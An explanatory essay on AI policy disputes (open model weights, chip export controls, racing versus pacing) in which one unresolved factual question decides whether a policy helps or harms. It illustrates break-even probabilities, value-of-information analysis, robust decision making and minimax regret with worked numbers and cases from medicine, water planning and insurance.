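# AI policy when one unresolved question decides whether an intervention helps or harms

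## What does it mean for a policy's sign to depend on one question?

Some AI policies would do good if a disputed factual claim is true and do harm if it is false. Three that come up often are publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, stopping a rival country from buying advanced chips, and racing competitors to build stronger systems. People who want much the same future take opposite sides on each, often because they disagree about the facts.

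A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, run the model and modify it. Nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company that only sells access over the internet can monitor its customers and cut them off. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable another way. If well-funded attackers can steal, copy or buy a substitute sooner than the volunteers who maintain public software can, withholding sets back these defenders more than the attackers. If the attackers can't get a substitute, withholding delays them, as its advocates intend.

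Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell abroad. The American controls on China cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical support, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In November 2026 the US government extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent, by requiring overseas data centres that serve such companies to identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Controls are meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to learn to make them. CSIS found in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*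 that controls on chipmaking equipment limited China's most advanced production in the near term but also added impetus to its long-standing effort to supply itself. Whether the policy helps or hurts the United States depends on which effect proves larger.

Holding back AI development makes the world safer if developers use the time well and no reckless rival overtakes them, but more dangerous if one does. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get there first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats a firm's speed of development as a number between zero, a full pause, and one, a race at maximum speed. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants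 companies to take enough time to make their models safe, wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have, and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Sign, size and values

The sign of an intervention is positive if its overall effect is better than not intervening, and negative if it is worse. Not knowing the sign is a different problem from not knowing the size. Suppose a ministry expects a programme to be worth between 2 and 40 units more than it costs. The ministry would like a more precise figure, since the money might do more elsewhere, but the programme beats doing nothing anywhere in that range. If the range instead runs from a loss of 20 to a gain of 10, expanding the programme may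 only do more damage. Disagreement about sign, unlike disagreement about size, can also lead funders to spend money working against each other.

Governments sometimes cannot tell whether a policy would help or harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined open weights in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* and concluded that models were changing too quickly to establish whether openness adds more risk than benefit overall. The factual questions it left open include how far open weights lower the barrier to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whether they help cyberattackers more than they help research on defence.

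NTIA also observed that some people count as benefits the same effects that others count as harms. Evidence about consequences does not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values. For example, the US and Chinese governments could agree on every fact about a chip control that sets back Chinese developers and still disagree about whether it was good.

Real disputes often mix the two kinds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking) or to pause. The choice depends largely on how bad it would be to lose control of such a system, relative to the benefit of winning safely. That figure combines a forecast of what an uncontrolled system would do with a judgement about how much worse the collapse of civilisation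 is than defeat by a rival, so two governments with identical forecasts might still set it differently.

### Cruxes

A crux is a disputed question whose answer would change what one should do. The term entered AI debates through "double crux", a technique for productive disagreement that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms", look for a second claim, preferably more concrete, on which they also disagree and which would change either person's mind about the first. For example, they may disagree about whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If both think schools should have uniforms if, and only if, this is true, they have found a double crux, and can investigate it by looking at schools.

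In *Double Crux*, Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if neither yet knows whether the "if" part is true. Sabien concedes that the technique hasn't been formally studied, so how well it changes minds is unknown. The concept is still useful without the technique because it separates the claims that support a recommendation from those that accompany it. Someone who favours chip controls may believe a dozen things about China's chip industry and still favour controls if ten of them turned out to be false.

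CFAR's instructions also allow for a second form of disagreement, in which two people both think a claim is likely but one gives it a 60% chance and the other 90%. This form is probably more common in policy, since few serious participants are certain either way. Whether the gap matters depends on what is at stake on each side, so it has to be calculated.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a policy gains 10 if the crux is true and loses 20 if it is false, while doing nothing yields 0. Gains and losses are in the same unit, such as lives or money.

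The usual way to combine the two outcomes is expected value. The UK government, in *The Green Book 2026*, its manual for appraising public proposals, gives the recipe: multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. If p is the probability that the crux is true, then

expected value = 10 × p − 20 × (1 − p) = 30p − 20.

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so the two options tie when 30p = 20, that is, when p = 2/3. This is the break-even probability: the probability of the favourable answer at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. For any gain and loss, with doing nothing at 0,

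break-even probability = loss / (gain + loss) = 20 / (10 + 20) = 2/3.

Above it the policy is worth doing on average, and below it is not.

Suppose Ana and Ben accept these numbers and care about exactly the same things, but Ana thinks the crux has a 0.6 chance of being true and Ben thinks 0.7. For Ana the policy is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she advises against it. For Ben it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so he advises in favour. Their estimates differ by only 0.1, but someone who heard only their recommendations might think they belonged to opposing camps. A third person who puts the probability at 0.1 would advise against the policy, as Ana does, even though their estimate is five times as far from hers as Ben's is.

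Ana believes the crux is more likely true than false but still says no, because when the loss is twice the gain, the policy needs a probability above two-thirds. If the loss were nine times the gain, it would need a probability above 0.9; if the two were equal, anything above one half would do. The break-even probability depends only on this ratio, so it is the same for a gain of 1,000 against a loss of 2,000 as for 10 against 20. Ben says yes, though he sees a 30% chance that the policy does harm. His expected value of +1 is a weighted average of the only two possible outcomes, a gain of 10 and a loss of 20.

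This is also a reason to insist on numbers instead of words. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who found at the CIA in the 1950s that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the example, the policy is worth −14 at 20% and +4 at 80%, so a committee could unanimously sign a statement about the crux while its members completely disagreed about the policy.

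The method has limits. The UK government warns that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and that a risk-averse decision maker may reasonably turn down an option with high rewards and high risks. Ben could accept his own expected value of +1 and still hesitate over a 30% chance of losing 20.

### Does one question really carry the sign?

Advocates who feel confident about a claim have a motive to say that whether a policy helps or harms depends entirely on it. An analyst can check this by switching the claim from true to false, holding the other assumptions fixed, and seeing whether the recommendation flips. The analyst can then repeat the test while varying the other assumptions within their plausible ranges. If the recommendation flips every time, the claim determines the policy's sign. If it flips only for some values of the other assumptions, those assumptions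 need arguing about too.

Appraisers of ordinary public spending do something similar. The UK government expects officials to calculate "switching values" for at least their preferred option. A switching value is how far a key variable would have to move before the option stopped being value for money. A break-even probability is a switching value for one variable, the probability that the crux is true.

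In the running example, suppose the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 12 and the loss anywhere from 15 to 25. The question is a crux throughout these ranges, since a true answer always means a gain and a false answer always means a loss. But suppose the policy also has a side effect that occurs whatever the answer. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, a side benefit of 25 changes the outcomes to +35 and +5, so the policy is worth doing either way. A side cost of 15 changes them to −5 and −35, so it is never worth doing. In both cases the question is no longer a crux, even if it is still hotly disputed. For this gain and loss, it remains a crux only while the side effect is between −10 and +20.

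Across those same ranges for gain and loss (and no side effect), the break-even probability moves from about 0.56 to about 0.76, and both Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.7 fall inside that band. If the gain is 12 and the loss is 15, Ana favours the policy, with an expected value of +1.2. If the gain is 8 and the loss is 25, Ben opposes it, with an expected value of −1.9. People close to break-even therefore have to argue about the sizes of the gain and loss as well as the crux until somebody settles it, after which the exact sizes no longer affect the recommendation.

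Commey's model of weight release lets us apply this test to a plausible single crux: how fast sophisticated attackers could obtain a substitute for a withheld AI model. In the simplest version, faster substitution always strengthens the case for release, and there can be one exact speed above which release is better than control. But there is no such speed if other effects are large enough. Control is better at every speed if misuse by casual, low-skilled users is severe enough or irreversible losses are large enough, and release is better even when attackers are slow if the benefits of wide access are large enough. Side effects of the same kind ruled out the crux in the running example.

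Commey then ran a fuller version, which compares four release policies, on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers found substitutes slowest (the bottom quarter of the range) and in 12.9% of those where they found them fastest (the top quarter). It was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and in 38.2% of those in the highest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Still, they suggest that the argument about open weights depends on several important questions, not only on whether attackers could find a substitute anyway.

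The same check applies to a commentator's one-sentence claims. The Brookings article *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen chip controls* bases its advice on a single forecast, arguing that a more relaxed posture seems right without the prospect of imminent superintelligence to justify the toughest possible controls. We can test this by assuming superintelligence is decades away and asking whether any other reason for strict controls, such as keeping chips from China's military, would be strong enough alone. Someone who answers yes would keep the controls whatever the forecast, so the arrival date of superintelligence is not a crux for them.

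Some policies will have several cruxes, and some may be affected by what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls crucial considerations, ideas that could radically change one's priorities. If the test does show that a policy depends on a single question, Ana and Ben can ask what it would take to find out who is right, which is better than repeating their recommendations to each other.

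## How much is it worth to find out before acting?

Suppose Ana and Ben can buy a study of the crux before they choose. Whether they should depends on how much better they expect their choice to be once they have seen the result. Value-of-information analysis quantifies that improvement. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) to make probability and utility theory usable for practical sampling problems, and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. In *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, Bickel (2008) recounts that Raiffa and Schlaifer spent much of their effort on the kind of choice Ana and Ben face, between one action with a known payoff and another with an uncertain one.

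Information has value for a decision only if it might change the decision. If Ben would go ahead with the policy whatever the study found, the study has no value for his decision.

### Perfect information

The simplest case is an adviser who is certain to give the right answer. The expected value of perfect information is the expected value of choosing after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice available now.

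The policy in the running example gains 10 if the crux is true and loses 20 if it is false. Someone who will hear the answer first acts only if the crux is true, so they get 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, which averages 10p. Someone who has to choose now gets 0 by doing nothing or 30p − 20 by acting, and picks the larger. So

value of perfect information = 10p − max(0, 30p − 20).

Below the break-even probability of 2/3, doing nothing is the better choice and the formula reduces to 10p. Above it, acting is better and the formula becomes 10p − 30p + 20, or 20 × (1 − p). For any gain and loss,

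value of perfect information = the smaller of p × gain and (1 − p) × loss.

Ana thinks the policy has a 0.6 chance of helping and would turn it down. If she is wrong, she misses a gain of 10, so finding out is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her. Ben puts the chance at 0.7 and would go ahead. If he is wrong, he causes a loss of 20, so finding out is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 to him. The answer is worth the same to both of them, even though they give opposite advice about the policy.

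The value of finding out peaks at the break-even probability, where it is 20/3, or about 6.7. It falls on both sides, to 1 for someone who gives the crux a probability of 0.1. At 0.5, where people are most unsure about the crux itself, the value is only 5, because with a loss twice the gain they are already fairly comfortable deciding against the intervention.

The value of information grows with the stakes, unlike the break-even probability. For a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 2,000, the value of information peaks at about 667.

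### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies sometimes give wrong results. We calculate the expected value of imperfect information in the same way as that of perfect information, except that the decision-maker chooses after seeing a result that may be wrong.

Someone at p = 0.5 would not act without further evidence. If a study is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, it has a 50% chance of giving them a favourable result, which raises the probability of the crux to 0.8. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to 0.2, and the person does nothing, as they would have done without the study. The study is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.

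If the study is right only 70% of the time, acting on a favourable result is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A favourable result comes half the time, so the study is worth 0.5. At 65% accuracy, acting on a favourable result would be worth 6.5 − 7 = −0.5, so the person would do nothing whatever the result, and the study would be worth nothing. For someone who starts with a probability of 0.5, the study has value only if its accuracy exceeds two-thirds.

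This threshold depends on the probability a person starts with. The table gives the value of the same studies, before subtracting their cost, to people with different starting probabilities.

| Probability of the crux | Right 65% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 (Ana) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 2/3 (break-even) | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6.7 |
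| 0.7 (Ben) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Even a weak study is useful to someone near the break-even point of 2/3, but someone far from it needs a very accurate one. At 0.1, for example, the study would have to be correct about 95% of the time. Ana and Ben should both be willing to give up 1 unit for the 80% study. Either result would also lead them to agree on the policy, though they would still disagree about the probability. A favourable result would move Ana to about 0.86 and Ben to 0.90, both above the break-even point, and an unfavourable one would move them to 0.27 and 0.37, both below it.

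Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For the 80% study in the running example, the thresholds are 1/3 and 8/9 if the study is free. If it costs 1 unit, they narrow to about 0.42 and 0.83.

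A study's value depends on which errors it makes as well as how often it makes them. At p = 0.5, a study that is right 90% of the time when the crux is true and 70% of the time when it is false is worth 1.5. If the two figures are swapped, it is worth 2.5, because wrongly going ahead loses 20 while wrongly holding back forgoes only 10. Someone who fears a large loss should look for a study that rarely finds the crux true when it is false.

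An imperfect study may not be worth buying even when perfect information would be very valuable. Bickel describes an oil company that expects a well to earn $10 million on average, with a 31% chance of losing money. Perfect information would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value, where 1 would be perfect. Bickel's formulas put the survey's value at only about $0.8 million, or $1.3 million if the company is as averse to risk as the example assumes. Bickel rejects the arguments that the survey must be worth buying because it costs less than $4 million, or that it must be worth $2 million because it is half as good as perfect information.

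The values of separate studies also don't simply add up. Suppose a policy gains 10 if two unrelated claims are both true and loses 20 otherwise, and each claim has a 0.5 chance of being true. Learning that one of them is true raises the policy's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, which is still below the 2/3 needed to break even. A perfect answer to either question alone is therefore worth nothing, and a funder who judged the two research proposals separately would reject both. But perfect answers to both questions are worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

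### Adopt the treatment or fund another trial?

Health economists use these calculations to decide whether a health service should adopt a treatment or pay for more evidence. In one of their best examples, many doctors thought a treatment helped, but it turned out to kill patients.

For about thirty years, doctors around the world routinely gave people with serious head injuries corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, hoping to prevent lethal swelling of the brain. Nineteen trials between 1972 and 1995 did not settle whether this worked. In *Expected health benefits of additional evidence*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2013) used those trials to assess whether a much larger trial, CRASH, had been worth funding given what people knew at the time.

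On deaths alone, the pooled evidence favoured steroids, with a 26% chance that they did harm. If British doctors had followed that evidence and given steroids to everyone with a severe head injury, the expected loss from being wrong was 40 deaths a year. This is (1 − p) × loss from the running example, where a 26% chance of harm is multiplied by an average of roughly 150 extra deaths a year if steroids were harmful.

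Claxton and colleagues then counted disability too, by measuring outcomes in years of full health. In the old trials, steroids seemed to leave more survivors severely disabled or in a vegetative state. On the new measure, the trials no longer favoured steroids, and the probability that steroids were of no benefit was 63%. Certainty about their effect was now worth 1,067 years of full health annually in the UK.

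CRASH could not report before 2004, and Claxton and colleagues assumed that its results would stay useful until 2015. Over that period, after discounting future benefits, perfect information was worth 8,946 years of full health. The trial cost £2.2 million, which could have bought about 110 such years elsewhere in the National Health Service. Buying 8,946 years that way would have cost £179 million. *Methods to place a value on additional evidence* (McKenna, Griffin and colleagues, 2016), which contains a later version of the analysis, gives an equivalent figure of £205 million. Both figures are upper limits, since no trial is certain to be right, but they are more than 80 times the cost of the trial.

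The organisers stopped CRASH early, after 10,008 patients. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reported in *International MRC trial finds a routine treatment for head injury* (2004) that 21% of patients on steroids had died within two weeks, against 18% of those on a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 32 people treated, according to The Bottom Line's *CRASH 1*. Claxton and colleagues used only evidence from before the trial, but they chose a case whose result they already knew. The case is therefore more useful for illustrating the method than for judging how well it picks trials in advance.

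Their other example, streptokinase, shows when to stop running trials. The drug dissolves blood clots, and researchers tested it repeatedly in heart attack patients. After an early trial in 1969, there was still a 31% chance that it didn't work, and certainty was worth 6,264 deaths avoided a year in the UK. That value fell to 306 deaths a year by 1974 and 27 by 1979, yet trials continued into the late 1980s. Some of these may have helped doctors choose between clot-dissolving drugs, but they added little evidence on whether streptokinase beat no treatment, and they assigned patients to go without a drug that almost certainly worked. Claxton and colleagues estimate that just before the 1979 trial reported, getting doctors to use streptokinase would already have prevented 5,696 deaths a year, so persuading people to act on the evidence was by then worth far more than collecting more of it.

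Williams, Ker and colleagues (2022), in *A cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis to inform future research*, examined whether to give tranexamic acid to everyone aged 70 or over with a mild head injury, without waiting for a brain scan, or to fund a full trial, CRASH-4, first. The drug reduces bleeding and costs £1.50 a dose. No trial had tested it in all such patients, so they borrowed an estimate of its effect from patients whose scans had shown bleeding. On that assumption, the drug was 86% likely to be worth its cost, and perfect information was worth £22.4 million to the UK over twenty years.

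They then assumed that the drug was less effective in this wider group, cutting deaths by 5% instead of 30%. Its chance of being worth the cost fell to 56%, and the value of perfect information rose to £71.7 million. The more pessimistic assumption made the trial more valuable because it brought the decision closer to break-even. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder*, an economic evaluation of bladder tests, shows the same pattern, with the value of information spiking at the prices for health where the preferred strategy changes.

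Williams and colleagues also found that nearly all the value of further information came from learning how the drug affects deaths and how well patients recover from mild head injuries. Every other group of inputs they tested separately had a value of zero, because learning more about it would not have changed the decision. Similarly, in *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests*, an evaluation of tests for kidney injury, perfect information about everything was worth about £66 million, but better measurements of patients' quality of life were worth £0.

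But a funder, like the oil company, needs to know the value of the specific study it would fund. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate this for CRASH-4, so their figures show that the trial could be worth its cost, but not that its design is the right one.

### When the inputs are in doubt

The probabilities in the steroid and streptokinase calculations came from earlier trials. AI policy usually has no comparable evidence. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for assessing the risks of the most capable AI systems, argues that assigning probabilities to known events is only part of the difficulty, because nobody can list all the relevant events. A value-of-information calculation therefore leaves out any harm that no one has thought of.

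A group can still make some progress without agreeing on p. In the running example, a conclusive answer that costs 3 units is worth buying for anyone whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.85. A committee whose members range from 0.4 to 0.8 can therefore commission the study without first deciding which of them is right. They do need to agree roughly how far to trust it. If Ben believes in a test that Ana considers little better than a coin toss, its result won't resolve their disagreement. And if the members' probabilities range from 0 to 1, or they refuse to give any, they need a way of choosing that doesn't rely on probabilities.

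An answer also has to arrive in time. CRASH-4 began in April 2021, and in March 2026 it was still recruiting and expected to finish in January 2028, according to Tundra Space's *Clinical Randomisation of an Anti-fibrinolytic in Symptomatic Mild Head Injury*. Seven years is tolerable for a cheap drug that will still be in use afterwards. A delay that long would make the answer useless for a question about the current generation of AI models, which NTIA already found to be changing too fast for a firm conclusion about open weights. Other questions, such as whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system, may have no conclusive answer until someone builds one. For these, only imperfect early signs are available beforehand, and they are useful only if they meet the accuracy threshold. Waiting for them can also do harm, and between rivals even free information can increase the danger.

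Disputes about the size of the payoffs matter less than one might expect, at least while everyone agrees which outcome is the good one. If the gain could be anywhere from 8 to 12 and the loss anywhere from 15 to 25, either recommendation could flip, but perfect information is still worth between 4.8 and 7.2 to Ana and between 4.5 and 7.5 to Ben. They can agree that it is well worth giving up 3 to get the answer while still arguing about how bad the loss would be. The steroid case shows the danger of leaving a payoff out altogether, since including disability reversed the recommended treatment.

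All these values assume that the decision maker will act on the result. Claxton and colleagues point out that research improves health only if doctors change what they do. If there is an even chance that a government would drop a favoured policy after bad news, a study worth 3.4 to Ben is worth only 1.7 to that government. Before paying for a study, a funder can ask the officials which result would make them change the policy.

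## What can be chosen when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Ana and Ben at least have probabilities to compare. Members of other groups may refuse to give any, or may disagree about what the policy would cause. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best relates actions to consequences.

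Policymakers usually settle on a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it. Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation accept that this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast until it is too late to act, or agree on one and adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

RAND researchers developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 as an alternative. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and looks for the assumptions under which it would fail. The aim is to find a robust option, one that does acceptably under every answer considered plausible, though it may be best under none. A typical RDM question is what we would have to believe to choose option B over option A. This is close to the test for a crux, except that RDM uses a computer to vary many assumptions at once.

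### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet rising demand by increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. In 2007 a RAND team helped the agency revisit the plan, which had ignored climate change.

In an RDM analysis, the people involved first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and whether the agency could meet its recycling and groundwater targets.

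Next, the analysts run the plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions. Water planners had usually tested their plans against at most a handful of scenarios. The RAND team ran hundreds of cases, and the plan failed in 120 of a representative sample of 200.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. The plan became too expensive when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan generally did reasonably well.

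Finally, the group revises the plan, tests the new versions and compares the benefits and drawbacks of each. The RAND team compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans, under which the agency would check every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large, and act if it had. Adding these checks to the existing plan, without otherwise changing its early steps, cut the failures from 120 to about 30. Adding every early improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but made the plan harder to carry out. The agency chose an adaptive plan that failed in 25 of the 200 cases, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years.

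Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. They only had to agree that the agency should be able to cope with a drought, without accepting a forecast of one. RAND is describing its own work, though. The drop from 120 failures to 25 happened in a model, and nobody has measured how many shortages the new plan prevented.

### When one assumption decides the sign

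A second RAND case is closer to the AI disputes because the parties disagreed about whether a policy helped or harmed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. In 2002, Congress created a federal guarantee against very large losses, on the condition that insurers offer the coverage again. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, a central question was whether it saved or cost taxpayers money.

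The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the federal terrorism insurance program cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. The RAND team could not predict what Congress would do either, so they varied the compensation from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses. They ran their model thousands of times with different values for 17 uncertain factors. Whether the program cost or saved taxpayers money depended most on this compensation and on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11. If the two agencies had assumed almost any compensation above zero, they would have concluded that the program saved taxpayers money.

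Congress renewed the guarantee. The analysis had shown that anyone opposing it on grounds of cost had to argue that politicians would give uninsured owners almost nothing after an attack on that scale. It had shown this without assigning a probability to what a future Congress would do.

### Minimax regret

Once analysts know where each option fails, RDM researchers often compare the options by regret, which is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state of the world. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities.

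Suppose Ana and Ben find a third option, a limited version of the policy with extra safeguards. This hedge yields +4 if the crux is true and −3 if it is false.

| Option | Payoff if true | Payoff if false | Regret if true | Regret if false | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | +4 | −3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The hedge has the smallest worst regret, although it is not the best option in either state. Without the hedge, the rule would have selected abstaining.

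A more cautious rule, maximin, chooses the option with the best worst-case payoff. The worst payoffs are −20 for acting, 0 for abstaining and −3 for the hedge, so maximin chooses abstaining. When doing nothing is sure to yield 0, maximin rules out every policy that could do any harm, however much good it might do. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, describes maximin's results as often too conservative. Minimax regret is less one-sided because it also counts a missed gain as a loss.

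The hedge does well on expected value too. If p is the probability that the crux is true,

expected value of the hedge = 4p − 3 × (1 − p) = 7p − 3.

The hedge's expected value is above 0, the value of abstaining, when p is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. It is above 30p − 20, the value of acting, when p is less than 17/23, or about 0.74. The hedge therefore has the highest expected value of the three options when p is between these two figures.

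Ana, who puts the probability at 0.6, values the hedge at +1.2 and acting at −2. Ben, who puts it at 0.7, values the hedge at +1.9 and acting at +1. They gave opposite advice when the only choice was whether to act, but both now prefer the hedge. They can agree on it without settling whose estimate is right, as long as both accept that the probability is between 0.43 and 0.74.

People just outside this range give up little by agreeing to the hedge. A committee member at 0.4 would expect to do 0.2 better by abstaining than by hedging, and one at 0.8 would expect to do 1.4 better by acting. The hedge also makes further research somewhat less valuable, because choosing without that research now risks less. A perfect answer is worth 4.8 to Ana and 5.1 to Ben, down from 6 for each, which is still enough to justify spending 3.

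### Bad compromises

Some compromises are worse than either of the policies they combine. Suppose a half-measure yields −2 if the crux is true and −6 if it is false. Ana values it at −3.6 and Ben at −3.2, so each of them would rather act or abstain than adopt it. A chip control might have this result if it left a rival well supplied but alarmed the rival enough to build its own factories.

Simply doing less of the policy doesn't help either. If 40% of the policy has 40% of the effect, it yields +4 or −8, and its break-even probability is still 2/3. Below that, abstaining has a higher expected value, and above it, acting in full does. A hedge that gains 4 must lose less than 8 to be the best option at some probability. Ana and Ben's hedge meets this condition because its safeguards cut the loss by 85% but the gain by only 60%. So anyone proposing a compromise on an AI policy should be able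 to explain why it would cut the loss by a larger proportion than the gain.

### Who lists the futures?

The water plan failed in 120 of the RAND team's 200 futures, but that count depends on which futures the team included, so it can't be read as a 60% chance of failure. Adding more wet futures would have lowered the count without any change in California's climate. Someone who picks the plan with the fewest failures is in effect treating every listed future as equally likely. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe this as smuggling in probabilities by the back door, an objection they find hard to evade.

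Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that, instead of counting futures, an analyst could take the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence and count how many give an option an acceptable expected value. If no single set is the correct one, this count is not itself a probability. But they note that researchers in this field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct set.

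Minimax regret doesn't count futures, but adding a single future can change which option it selects. Suppose someone adds a future in which the crux is true but the hedge's safeguards backfire, so that the hedge loses 12 where acting would have gained 10. The hedge's worst regret rises to 22, and the rule now selects abstaining, whose worst regret is 10. This would happen even if everyone thought the new future extremely unlikely.

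The conditions under which a plan fails are more dependable than the number of futures in which it fails. Adding more wet futures to the analysis would not have changed the finding that the water plan was vulnerable to three developments occurring together. RDM analysts also search the wider range of assumptions for counterexamples to whatever option looks best, and encourage participants to suggest new futures and options. Like an expected-value calculation, these checks miss any danger that nobody has imagined.

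### An option that nobody wants

Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose someone proposes a crash version of the policy that yields +30 if the crux is true and −80 if it is false. Ana values it at −14 and Ben at −3, so neither would choose it. But it raises the best possible result when the crux is true from 10 to 30, and regrets are measured against the best result. The worst regret is now 30 for abstaining, 26 for the hedge and 80 for the crash version, while for acting it is still 20. The original policy therefore moves from last place to first under minimax regret.

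This reversal breaks Chernoff's condition, which holds that an option worth choosing from a long menu should still be worth choosing when the menu gets shorter. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, from the University of Washington, includes an exercise in constructing such a reversal. In politics, advocates could easily exploit this flaw by proposing a more extreme version of their policy to improve the original's ranking. Adding that option does not change the expected values of the original three, so Ana and Ben would still prefer the hedge.

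Counting the futures in which each option is best has a similar weakness. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to an election. If 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the mixture and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version.

Their remedy is a fixed standard of what is good enough. Ana and Ben could rule out any option that might lose more than 5, whatever else is available. This would exclude acting and the crash version, leaving the hedge and abstaining. The water agency used a similar standard. It measured costs against the original estimate, so adding another plan to the list could not turn a success into a failure.

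Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better than regret does. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no choice would involve any regret, but it would still be a catastrophe. RDM researchers defend regret by saying that decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish beside the alternatives. They may want that, but it is a weak reason to let an unwanted option change the decision. One difficulty with a fixed standard is that somebody has to set it. If Ana and Ben refused to risk losing more than 2, even the hedge would fail.

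### Does this waste evidence?

Suppose good evidence puts the probability of the crux at 0.05. The hedge still has the smallest worst-case regret, but its expected value is −2.65, compared with 0 for abstaining. Choosing the hedge because of its worst-case regret would mean ignoring that evidence, which would be a mistake.

The philosopher John Broome, whose view Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, concedes that the evidence about climate change does not fix all the relevant probabilities, but advises policymakers to make their best guesses and maximise expected value anyway. However, a policy can look good on the best guess and terrible on other probabilities that the evidence allows. If Ben's best guess is 0.7 but the evidence is also compatible with 0.4, acting has an expected value of +1 at 0.7 and −8 at 0.4. The hedge has an expected value of +1.9 at 0.7 and −0.2 at 0.4.

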